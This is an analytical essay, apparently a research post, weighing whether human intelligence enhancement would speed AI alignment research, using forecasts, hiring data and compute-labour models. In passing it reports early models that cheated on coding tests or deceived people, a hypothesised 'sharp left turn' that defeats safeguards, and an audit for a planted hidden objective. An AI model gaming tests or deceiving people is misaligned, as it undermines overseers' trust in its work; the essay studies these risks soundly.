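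Both groups had also underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Skill at forecasting elections and wars seems not to have carried over well to AI progress, although one surprising result isn't enough to judge how badly calibrated either group was.

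Nobody seems to have measured whether cognitive ability improves judgement on difficult questions that give no feedback for years. An experiment could partly test this by asking people of different measured ability to assess proofs, designs or alignment proposals, some containing errors that the researchers had planted. The share of faulty items each person accepted would directly estimate the first column in the table above. The experiment would not cover errors that the researchers themselves could not recognise, which are the ones that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most.

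### Able people who ignore AI risk

The behaviour of people who already have very high IQs is also evidence about judgement. The commenter cited earlier pointed out that almost none of the world's 11 million or so people with IQs above 145 work on AI risk. Ten years ago, the commenter wrote under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one could say that these people had never thought about AI, but that explanation no longer works. The commenter also noted how long it took anyone to write down quite obvious strategic arguments. If intelligence adds little to strategic competence, enhancement would not fix humanity's main weakness and might create harder strategic problems.

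Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking about how strategically competent people would be after large-scale enhancement. He guesses that strategic competence is like solving deep philosophical problems, understanding other people, organising large groups and wisdom. He thinks extra IQ can make up for a lack of the other, unidentified traits that these require, but only inefficiently, and only if people also have good ideas to learn from. A very intelligent person with no gift for empathy could learn to understand others, but only with great effort. He therefore sees a strong case for improving how enhanced children grow up, as well as for enhancement. Another reader wanted a "WQ" test for wisdom and suspected that wisdom is easier to teach than IQ but harder to raise biologically.

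Such counts depend heavily on the assumed average IQ. The commenter got the disputed figure of 11 million from an AI system, which had apparently assumed a worldwide average of 100. With an average of 90, the estimate fell to about 1 million. A calculation by region gave 7.5 million, or 6 to 7 million with a lower figure for China. Benson-Tilsen warned that national averages are unreliable, partly because some samples may come only from a country's richest cities.

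The commenter's argument would be weaker if fewer people were above 145, because the relevant comparison is how much more often very able people work on alignment than others do. In the earlier illustration, with 11 million people above 145, about 1 in 37,000 of them worked on alignment, compared with about 1 in 12 million of everyone else, which makes them about 300 times as likely to do so. If only 1 million people are above 145, they would be about 3,500 times as likely. The relationship can therefore be very strong even if "almost none of them" work on alignment. The ratio probably exaggerates the link with strategic competence, though, because alignment research also requires technical skills that few people below 145 have.

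The argument also assumes that ignoring AI risk is a mistake. Many very able people may have considered the danger and concluded that it is small or that others are better placed to help. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would mostly have agreed that it is small. The commenter's evidence is not evidence of poor judgement if the superforecasters were right. If they were wrong, even people selected for good judgement missed the danger, so it is harder to expect that higher IQ would be enough.

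Strategic success also depends on more than individuals. *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, a 2026 essay on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get many people to cooperate, and much less from clever scheming. It cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ is only modestly correlated with a person's income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with national outcomes. If higher average IQ causes better national outcomes, raising the intelligence of a whole society would improve its decisions more than the behaviour of a few geniuses suggests. But rich countries also feed and teach their children better, which raises test scores, so much of the correlation could come from wealth raising IQ.

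Von Neumann, whom supporters of enhancement often use as their benchmark, shows how far a person's intelligence can exceed their judgement. In 1950 he reportedly favoured an immediate nuclear attack on the Soviet Union because he believed war was inevitable. The Cold War ended without that war. He may have misjudged the odds less badly than it seems in hindsight, but he could not have used mathematics to determine whether war was inevitable.

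## Does alignment lack ideas or people?

Better ideas and better judgement would speed up alignment research only if a shortage of them is holding the field back. Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI think the field has an insight bottleneck, meaning that progress is limited by a lack of rare, difficult ideas, so adding researchers of the same ability helps little. Others in the field see a headcount bottleneck, meaning that progress is limited by the number of competent people and the hours they can work.

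### Why ideas might be the limit

The argument for an insight bottleneck rests on the premises that alignment researchers get weak feedback, that they may get only one real test of their methods, and that much of the work must be done in sequence.

Capabilities researchers get much better feedback than alignment researchers, because they can check whether a system's scores improve. Benson-Tilsen therefore argues that alignment needs abler people than building AGI does. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein as proof that a few people can reach the right answer from very little evidence. He worked out general relativity mainly by thinking, decades before engineers could see its effects on satellite clocks.

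Soares has also described a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's abilities spread quickly to many new tasks while its good behaviour does not. Safeguards that had worked until then would fail, and he thinks most current research proposals neglect this. If he is right, developers could spend years building well-behaved systems and learn little about a system that goes through this change. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, holds a milder version of this view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he wrote that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but that this does not mean researchers have solved the problem.

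### Serial and parallel work

Some work goes faster with more people. For example, a hundred testers can look for faults in a hundred systems at once. Other work is serial, meaning each step needs the result of the one before, so adding people doesn't speed it up.

Yudkowsky argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) that the length of this chain of steps was the most likely reason people would fail to build a friendly AI (FAI) in time. He expected friendly AI to depend more on mathematics and insight, while people could assemble an unfriendly one from many separate pieces using more computing power. He suspected that slower economic growth would help, because it would leave more years for the work that has to be done in sequence.

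Soares later illustrated the idea with round numbers. In his example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of them, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four lines of thought that each take 25 years. These four can run in parallel, but the whole job takes at least 25 years however many people join. The table adds the effect of enhancement, assuming it doubles everyone's working speed.

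| Researchers | Speed of each | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ordinary | 50 |
| 40 | ordinary | 25 |
| 400 | ordinary | 25 |
| 20 | doubled | 25 |
| 400 | doubled | 12.5 |

In an illustration with figures Soares made up, recruiting more researchers shortens the job until there are 40 of them, and after that only faster thinking does. He says his real view is more complicated.

He bases the long serial pieces on the history of mathematics and physics. Fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in the techniques but less attached to the concepts, finds a better starting point. If alignment needs three such turnovers, he argues, nobody can fit them into five years. This history supports the case for enhancement less than the table does. If a new generation has to grow up each time, quicker thinking would save little time, unless smarter people could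 give up a bad concept themselves.

Soares thinks that many people can share the work of observing how existing systems behave, while theory is mostly serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before. People disagree about how much theory alignment needs, and so about how serial it is. When somebody asked on LessWrong in 2020, *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, one reader cited an interview in which Paul Christiano appears to reject the claim that it is. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and once led OpenAI's alignment team. The case that alignment research is serial is mostly an analogy with other sciences, and nobody has measured how serial it is.

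### How able a researcher would need to be

A shortage of ideas is a reason for enhancement only if people alive today can't supply them quickly enough. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks some people today can supply them. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he argued that most of the field avoids its hard problems and works on easier ones instead.

He attributes most of this to selection. One newcomer works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months she realises she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Another newcomer chooses an easier problem, gets results, and keeps his funding. Others notice the hard problem, see no way to approach it, and return to an easier one without quite admitting it to themselves. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core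 problems of AGI alignment* (2025) warns of the same self-deception and recommends deciding openly against the hard work, which can require great personal sacrifice.

Wentworth recommends recruiting people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc. He says physicists who understand the hard problems tend to see immediately how to start on them, whereas most newcomers have been fairly typical science undergraduates from university clubs. American universities award about 2,000 physics doctorates a year, so by his estimate many people already have the necessary ability and knowledge.

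Two people who later reviewed the essay for LessWrong disagreed about it. One thought much of what Wentworth criticises is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. The other found his account of avoidance insightful, but thought people with good research taste (skill at choosing worthwhile problems and experiments) can also do great work by following their curiosity.

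Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment takes much more ability. He has written that he is very intelligent but too dumb even to get started on it, and that smarter people he worked with also failed. His experience is relevant, but it can't show whether they lacked ability, a good approach or enough years. Another forum user replied that the ability an idea requires is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for society. The work of Newton, Maxwell and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, probably took more ability than developing decent steam engines or rockets, but the engines and rockets took more people and time. Benson-Tilsen guessed that alignment is hard in both ways.

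Muehlhauser questioned the case for enhancement in 2013, doubting that alignment needed people with IQs above 200. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve it in 50 to 150 years, provided they worked on the right problems and were not racing against the easier task of building an unsafe AI. This estimate was a quick judgement made without a calculation. He was also not confident that rationality and the philosophical skill he found lacking improve with IQ above about 140.

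Even so, the estimate can show how much time enhancement might save if ability only affects speed. If the work takes 100 years from 2013, the middle of Muehlhauser's range, and enhanced researchers double the pace from 2055, it would end in 2084 instead of 2113. That helps only if governments can hold back AGI until 2084. Yudkowsky and Soares also think many enhanced researchers would need years or decades after a halt in AI development, and could not win a race against AI companies over the next six years.

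### Why people might be the limit

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, complained that almost nobody was working on alignment. He accepted an estimate of about 300 full-time technical alignment researchers and guessed that at least 100,000 people worked on machine learning. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its team for aligning systems more capable than humans. He argued that the lack of progress was almost no evidence that alignment was hard, because an effort that small could not have built GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

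Like Wentworth, Aschenbrenner thought hardly anyone was working on the core difficulties. But he was sceptical of abstract theory and expected experiments on real models to solve the problem. He wanted the best machine learning researchers to work on it in billion-dollar projects modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines.

Some researchers still think the outcome depends mainly on effort. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, considers risk "very elastic to how much people try", according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He believes international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%. Jan Leike of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable, although some early models trained heavily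 by trial and error cheated on coding tests or deceived people. He told readers of Transformer that people still have to do the work.

The field has grown since Aschenbrenner's essay. A count from September 2025 lists about 620 full-time technical staff at 68 organisations, and roughly 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The count's fitted curve shows technical staff growing by 21% a year, which doubles their number in under four years.

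These figures are rough. The count lists the non-profit Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. But a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that his group had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that the list omitted many Chinese groups and people who study alignment in ordinary university departments. Even if the true total were five times as high, it would be only about 3% of Aschenbrenner's 100,000.

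### What the field says it lacks

Alignment organisations turn away nearly all competent applicants, which they would not do if the field were simply short of people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of three years of posts about hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in the field in 2026, though many of these programmes admit fewer than 3% of applicants. If only half of those fellows stayed in the field, they would still outnumber the technical staff in the 2025 count. MATS, one of the most prestigious programmes, reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety.

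Supervisors are much harder to find than newcomers. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations mostly hire people who need little guidance. The hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also had the most trouble finding people who could lead work independently.

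Other shortages have little to do with research ability. Barnes (2025) reported in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that leaders of AI safety organisations struggled to find chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. The *Talent Constraints* review adds research managers, security specialists and grantmakers.

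Jobs, access to systems and computing power matter too. According to MATS Research, some large organisations could have supervised more people, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from hiring. Outsiders can't study how safety methods work inside a commercial product without access to a leading company's systems. Many experiments also need more computing power than a small group can afford.

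Researchers also say they are short of ideas, or at least of people who can choose between them. MATS Research found strong current demand for "iterators", who quickly run experiments on an existing line of research. But most of the technical organisations expected "connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine work. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which ones matter.

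The 2026 position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that structural barriers limit alignment research. It disputes the assumption that the limit is a lack of capability and that the work will therefore speed up as AI systems improve. The paper is about AI, but if the barriers are structural, enhanced people would probably face them too.

Hiring surveys are good evidence about shortages in the present field, but poor evidence about whether a lack of insight is holding back progress, because managers can't advertise for an idea that nobody has had. The respondents also lead the organisations that Wentworth accuses of choosing easy problems, so they would be unlikely to report that their own approach needs to change.

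A shortage of supervisors might also end fairly soon. Suppose each senior researcher trains three juniors at a time, juniors take four years to become senior, and 80% of them stay in the field. Starting with 100 senior researchers, the field would have 340 after four years and more than 1,100 after eight, if it had the money to employ them. Enhanced children born in 2030 would still be at primary school eight years later.

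### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

Doubling the number of researchers should roughly double progress if headcount is the limit, but it should barely change progress on the hardest problems if ideas are the limit. Benson-Tilsen thinks extra resources have helped alignment little or not at all so far, but the available data mostly cover easier problems.

One project used a language model to classify 55,794 papers that the three main machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. It labelled 48 papers from 2022 as AI safety and 744 from 2025, a 15-fold rise, while the number of technical staff roughly doubled and the conferences accepted about 2.5 times as many papers overall. People outside the specialist organisations seem to have written most of the additional safety papers. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a verified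 link to a safety organisation or funder on the project's list. Papers per specialist therefore rose much less than the totals suggest.

These counts show no sign that the field is running out of things to publish, which fits the headcount account. But Wentworth would also expect them to rise, since people who choose easy problems get publishable results. About 73% of the safety papers fall into four categories:

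- interpretability, which examines how models work internally
- alignment training
- robustness to hostile inputs
- red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave

Only 27 of the 2,328 papers (1.2%) are about agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a machine to have goals. Many theorists publish on forums instead of at conferences, but the field's share of staff is similar. In the 2025 count, the three active agent foundations organisations had eight full-time staff between them, or 1.3% of the total. According to the count, MIRI's technical research ended in 2024, when it had ten staff.

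Few people have worked on alignment theory full time, so the lack of a solution is weak evidence that the theory is beyond human ability. Wentworth's selection argument could explain why so few stay, but so could a shortage of jobs.

Tests of existing models are more encouraging. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which summarises its author's intuitions, argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, including in how well they follow their developers' written rules. It adds that this improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. People who believe in an insight bottleneck can accept all of this, because the tests measure behaviour that people can still check.

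The two accounts also differ on how often independent groups should reach the same idea. Suppose that groups work independently and that each idea within the field's reach would occur to *m* of them on average. The chance that at least one group finds a given idea is then 1 − e^(−*m*).

| Average number of groups reaching each idea (*m*) | Ideas found by at least one group | Share of found ideas that two or more groups reach | Extra ideas found if the field doubles |
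|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 90% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% | 37% |
| 3 | 95% | 84% | 5% |

If groups often duplicate each other's ideas, the field has found most of what people of its present ability can find, and recruiting more of them would add little. If duplication is rare, recruiting more should help.

Nobody seems to have counted such duplicates across alignment research, but there are examples. In autumn 2023, two groups, one of them at Anthropic, published the same method within three weeks of each other. The method separates a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Both groups were building on published ideas, so their work was not fully independent.

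A contest that ARC ran in early 2022 dealt more directly with the hard problems. It offered prizes for ways of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that the first newcomer in Wentworth's example fails to solve, and received 197 proposals. Many of the winning proposals used the same few basic approaches, and none solved the problem. We would expect this result if insight were the bottleneck, but entrants had only a few weeks, and ARC's report on the problem had suggested where to start.

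### What each answer implies for enhancement

Enhancing human intelligence is most valuable if a lack of ideas limits alignment research and greater ability would produce them. If either condition is false, something cheaper or faster would probably help more.

| What holds alignment back | What would help soonest | What enhancement would add |
|---|---|---|
| Too few researchers or posts | Money and recruitment | More output per person, but perhaps fewer posts for others |
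| Too few supervisors | A few years of training and experience | Little, if the shortage ends before enhanced children grow up |
| Ideas that some living people could have | Recruiting those people and giving them time | Many more such people, and faster work |
| Ideas that need philosophical skill | Selecting and training people for it | Uncertain, since the skill may not rise with IQ |
| Ideas beyond anyone alive | A halt to AI development, to allow time for enhancement | Possibly the only way to reach a solution by human effort |

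For experimental work, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 points most clearly to a shortage of experienced people with good research taste. MIRI's claim matters most for theoretical work, but too few people have tried that work to tell whether ability is the obstacle.

Funders could test this without enhancing anybody by paying 100 physicists and mathematicians to work on the hard problems for five years. At $200,000 a year each, this would cost $100 million. If several made progress that sceptics accepted, the case for waiting for enhanced people would be much weaker. If they all got stuck in the same places, the case would be stronger, although they might have lacked time or philosophical skill rather than intelligence.

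## Work limited by computing power and work limited by thought

A hundred physicists and mathematicians working on alignment theory would cost their funder little beyond their salaries. A team that trains large models can spend more on computers than on people, and its members often have to wait for results. Enhancement would speed up researchers' thinking but not their computers, so its value depends partly on which kind of alignment work the enhanced people do.

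### What each kind of work uses

Theorists who look for proofs or try to define a concept such as "goal" need little more than a laptop. Interpretability research varies widely in how much computing power it needs. Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found the direction in models' internal activity that controls refusals, used existing open models and didn't need to train their own. At the other extreme, researchers at Anthropic tried in 2024 to list the features, or recognisable concepts, inside one of the company's commercial models. They thought that finding all of them would take much more computing power than training the model had.

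Training experiments take a lot of computing power because a team has to train several versions of a model and compare how they behave. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so somebody eventually has to repeat the experiment at close to full size. Nobody seems to have surveyed what resources each kind of alignment work uses, so the table gives only rough impressions.

| Kind of work | Computing power | Time | People |
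|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs and conceptual argument | A laptop | Months to decades, nearly all of it thinking | One or a few |
| Interpretability on small open models | One or a few specialised chips | Weeks to months | A small team |
| Testing finished models for faults | Enough to run the model many times | Days to months | From one person to hundreds of testers |
| Interpretability on the largest models | Possibly more than it took to train the model | Months to years | A large team with access to the model |
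| Training experiments on large models | Many chips for days or weeks per run | Months, much of it waiting | A team that includes specialist engineers |

Some people think computing power hardly matters for alignment. A contributor to the forum thread *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut* argued that the people on a project typically cost far more than $10,000 of computing. The contributor also doubted that AI companies' experiments would solve alignment, arguing that no experiment on present systems can deal with Soares's sharp left turn. The claim about costs is plausible for small projects but not for work like Anthropic's list of features.

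Small groups can sometimes get computing power free. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, runs a shared computing cluster for researchers, and its *New Project Approval Form* sets no limit on the chips or hours an approved project can use. Access to the models is harder to get. In Anthropic's exercise with a planted objective, the team that failed to find it could only send the model questions, while the three that succeeded could also study its internal workings and training data.

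### How computing power can cap the gain

Economists describe work that needs two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = [*γK*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

*Y* is research output, *K* is computing power, and *L* is effective labour, meaning the number of researchers multiplied by how much work each one does. All three start at 1. *γ* is the weight of computing power, between 0 and 1. *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *σ* is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so researchers with few chips can compensate by planning experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole project.

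When *σ* is 0.5, the formula becomes much simpler:

1/*Y* = *γ*/*K* + (1 − *γ*)/*L*

This is the same as adding up the time a project takes. Suppose computing power and labour have equal weight, and a project takes ten months, five waiting for computers and five thinking.

1. Doubling effective labour cuts the thinking to 2.5 months, so the project takes 7.5 months.
2. The team now completes 10 ÷ 7.5 = 1.33 times as many projects per year, a gain of a third.
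3. Even if the thinking took no time at all, the five months of waiting would remain, so output can never more than double.

If computing power has a weight of only 0.2, the same project takes two months of waiting and eight of thinking. Doubling effective labour cuts the total from ten months to six, which raises output by two thirds. Output can rise to at most five times its original level, however much labour increases, because the two months of waiting remain.

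| Weight of computing power | Output if effective labour doubles | Output if it rises tenfold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.96 times | 8.5 times | 50 times |
| 0.2 | 1.67 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 1.11 times | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

Forecasters of AI progress have made similar estimates without this formula. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagined an AI system that made the coding part of AI research about 100 times as fast. They guessed that research as a whole would be only about five times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives the same speedup if everything except coding has a weight of about 0.19.

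The elasticity matters little for small gains but a great deal for very large ones. The next table gives both inputs equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if effective labour doubles | Output if it rises tenfold | Output if it rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times | 1.98 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
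| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 4.6 times | 35 times |

Unless the elasticity is close to zero, doubling effective labour raises output by between a third and a half. Economists study the elasticity mainly to predict what would happen if millions of AI systems did research, and in that case the bottom and top rows differ enormously. A few hundred enhanced people would change a field's effective labour by much less, so the exact elasticity matters less for them.

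Abler researchers also have an advantage over more numerous ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI research, people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. Suppose that, because of this, twice as many researchers count as only 1.4 times the effective labour. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by 17%. If the same researchers each worked twice as fast, there would be no extra duplication and output would rise by 33%. (The 2026 model leaves out computing power for experiments, although the paper notes that it could be a strong complement to labour.)

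### Choosing better experiments

So far, higher ability has only made researchers faster. It might also give them better research taste, which in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes learning from experiments as well as choosing them. (The model is an updated version of Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast.) Taste affects how much each experiment is worth, so it multiplies the whole of the previous formula:

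output = *T* × *Y*

*T* is research taste, with the present level set at 1. If a team has enough computing power for 100 experiments a year, and ten of them are useful, then with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, working faster could not get it past 200 experiments a year, or 20 useful ones. If the team instead doubled its taste, so that its experiments were useful twice as often, it would get 20 useful ones from the same 100. Doubling both taste and working speed would produce about 27.

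The gain from better taste is also limited. In this example it is at most tenfold, which the team would reach if every experiment succeeded. The true limit is probably higher, because a well-chosen experiment can also answer a bigger question. Better taste is therefore worth far more than faster work to a team that is short of computing power.

The AI Futures forecasters expect the same pattern in AI companies. In their model, improvements in coding help less and less as computing power for experiments runs short, while improvements in taste can keep speeding up research. In the earlier forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a system with the best human researcher's full range of skills, including taste, would speed up progress 25-fold, compared with fivefold for one that was superhuman only at coding.

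The research group Forethought interviewed AI researchers about a similar situation, with abundant AI labour and limited computing power. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* summarises their estimates as between 2 and 20 times the present pace. Their suggestions included removing subtle bugs, stopping unpromising experiments early and running experiments at smaller scale. In the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, ceilings of 2 and 20 correspond to weights of 0.5 and 0.05 for computing power, so the interviewees disagreed about as much as the economists do.

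### Estimates from AI companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company that can replace people with computers will buy more computing power per employee. If wages doubled relative to computing prices and companies then used six times as much computing power per employee, the elasticity would be 2.58, because 2^2.58 is about 6. If they kept computing power per employee the same, the elasticity would be zero.

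Whitfill and Wu analysed 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, in two ways. They first counted all the computing power a company used for research and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes. They then counted the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, and the estimate was −0.10. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and large experiments almost perfect complements.

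The answers differ because computing became much cheaper, but the largest models grew faster than its price fell. When the measure is raw computing power, companies bought more as the price fell, which looks like substitution of computing for staff. When the measure is full-size experiments, the price of each one rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them. That suggests they couldn't replace the experiments with staff.

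Neither estimate is reliable. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of research. An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if the real ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

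The first estimate is also less stable than the second. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. The lower figure is just below 1, the border between substitutes and complements, though they describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. The second estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 in every check.

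In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They studied a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. They calculated that the loop would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%.

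They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per index point. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using AI, which they spread over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the real gain per point was probably smaller, although they expect it to rise as AI improves.

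This calculation measures how research responds to better AI, not how well people can replace computers, so it doesn't show which of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is right. But Cunningham and colleagues also point out that making people more productive raises research output by less, since labour is only one input. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If companies spend efficiently, an input's share of costs should match its weight in producing research. With a weight of one third for labour and an elasticity of 0.5, a fourfold rise in effective labour would increase output by only a third.

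Cunningham and colleagues suggest better ways to measure the elasticity. Companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. Or they could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Doubling may be too small a change for such a survey. With equal weights, managers who thought the elasticity was 0.5 would answer 33% for twice the researchers, and those who thought it was 2.58 would answer 47%. Rough guesses could easily hide that difference. For ten times the researchers, the answers would be 82% and about 360%.

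### How much better the best researchers' taste is

Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste for future work, so the available figures come from forecasters who asked AI researchers for their opinions. In their forecast accompanying the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a company's best researchers have about three times the taste of its median researchers.

According to a forum comment on the survey, respondents thought a company made up entirely of top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one made up entirely of median researchers, but only 2.5 times as fast as a real company. Real companies already have some top people, who influence what everyone else works on. Alignment organisations also have some outstanding researchers, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to what enhanced colleagues would add.

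In the newer AI Futures model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 SDs above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Each SD therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5, the same figure as in the earlier illustration with Shockley's factors. The forecasters also surveyed 12 people and found that an SD was worth about as much near the top of the range as in the middle. They warn against relying heavily on such a small survey and describe many of the model's numbers as intuitive guesses.

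These SDs measure differences in taste among AI researchers, not IQ. If a gain of three SDs in IQ brought one SD of taste, output would be about 1.5 times as high, in addition to any gain in speed. If it brought three, output would be about 3.5 times as high. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, and the pattern may not continue beyond the best living researchers. If it did, somebody nine SDs above the median would choose research about 50 times as well as the median researcher, though the forum user who calculated this had no idea whether that was possible.

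Taste may also depend more on experience than on ability. Researchers learn which experiments are worth running partly by running them, and what they learn goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, enhanced newcomers would need a lot of computing power to develop good taste, and a shortage would slow them down as it would everyone else.

Alignment researchers agree to some extent about what good taste is. In 2026 Anthropic published TASTE, a test with 92 pairs of proposals for empirical safety research. AI systems have to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. By comparing the researchers with one another, Anthropic estimated that a human expert would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

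However, researchers can agree and still be wrong, and Wentworth accuses most of the field of choosing the wrong problems. An enhanced researcher with better taste than everyone else might score low on such a test.

### Which alignment work would gain most

No study has estimated an elasticity or a weight for alignment research, so any ranking is an inference from the formula and from data on AI companies. The next table uses guesses for the weights and assumes that the elasticity is 0.5, effective labour doubles, and taste improves by one SD, or 1.5 times.

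| Kind of work | Assumed weight of computing power | Output from doubled labour | Output with better taste as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs and conceptual argument | 0.02 | 1.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Interpretability on small open models | 0.2 | 1.67 times | 2.5 times |
| Training experiments on large models | 0.67 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |

On these assumptions, theory would gain the most from more intelligent researchers, because it is limited almost entirely by thought. If theory also needs ideas that nobody alive can have, enhancement could matter far more than these figures imply. But the figures are based on the assumption that faster thinking speeds up every part of the work, including the years a field may take to abandon a bad concept. Theorists also get weak feedback, so it may be harder for them to develop good research taste.

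Work on small models would probably gain nearly as much, and it lets researchers quickly check whether an idea works. Enhanced people might also move towards it. The AI Futures forecasters point out that a project with a lot of labour can switch to research that needs fewer experiments, which would raise the ceiling. This shift would help alignment only if results from small models also held for large ones.

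In experiments on large models, more intelligent researchers would gain little from working faster. Most of the benefit would come from choosing better experiments, which is especially valuable here because one badly designed training run can waste weeks of computing on thousands of chips. A company that could hire only a few enhanced researchers might therefore do best to let them decide which large experiments to run, while their colleagues carried them out.

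Routine testing would probably gain the least from higher intelligence. Once someone has designed a good test, running it on each new model takes time, access and computing power, and a brilliant tester would find few more faults than a careful one. Intelligence probably helps a good deal in designing new tests, though, because the designer has to imagine how a model might hide a fault.

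## Whether AI capabilities research would gain as much

Capabilities research, like alignment research, ranges from training runs on thousands of chips to theory that needs only a laptop, so people with enhanced intelligence could speed up much of it. Whether that would cancel their contribution to alignment depends on how much work each field has left when they start working, and on which field gains more from them.

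### A race with a late start

Suppose that at today's pace alignment needs 60 more years of work and dangerous AGI needs 30. If enhancement took effect today, alignment would finish first only if it sped up more than twice as much as capabilities research. But enhanced children would have to grow up first, and if they started work in year 20, alignment would have 40 years of work left and capabilities research would have 10, so alignment would have to speed up more than four times as much.

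More generally, if enhanced researchers arrive in year *T*, multiply the pace of alignment by *m* and multiply the pace of capabilities research by *k*, alignment finishes first only if:

*m* ÷ *k* > (60 − *T*) ÷ (30 − *T*)

| Year enhanced researchers arrive | Alignment work left | Capabilities work left | How many times more alignment must speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 years | 30 years | 2 |
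| 10 | 50 years | 20 years | 2.5 |
| 20 | 40 years | 10 years | 4 |
| 25 | 35 years | 5 years | 7 |
| 29 | 31 years | 1 year | 31 |

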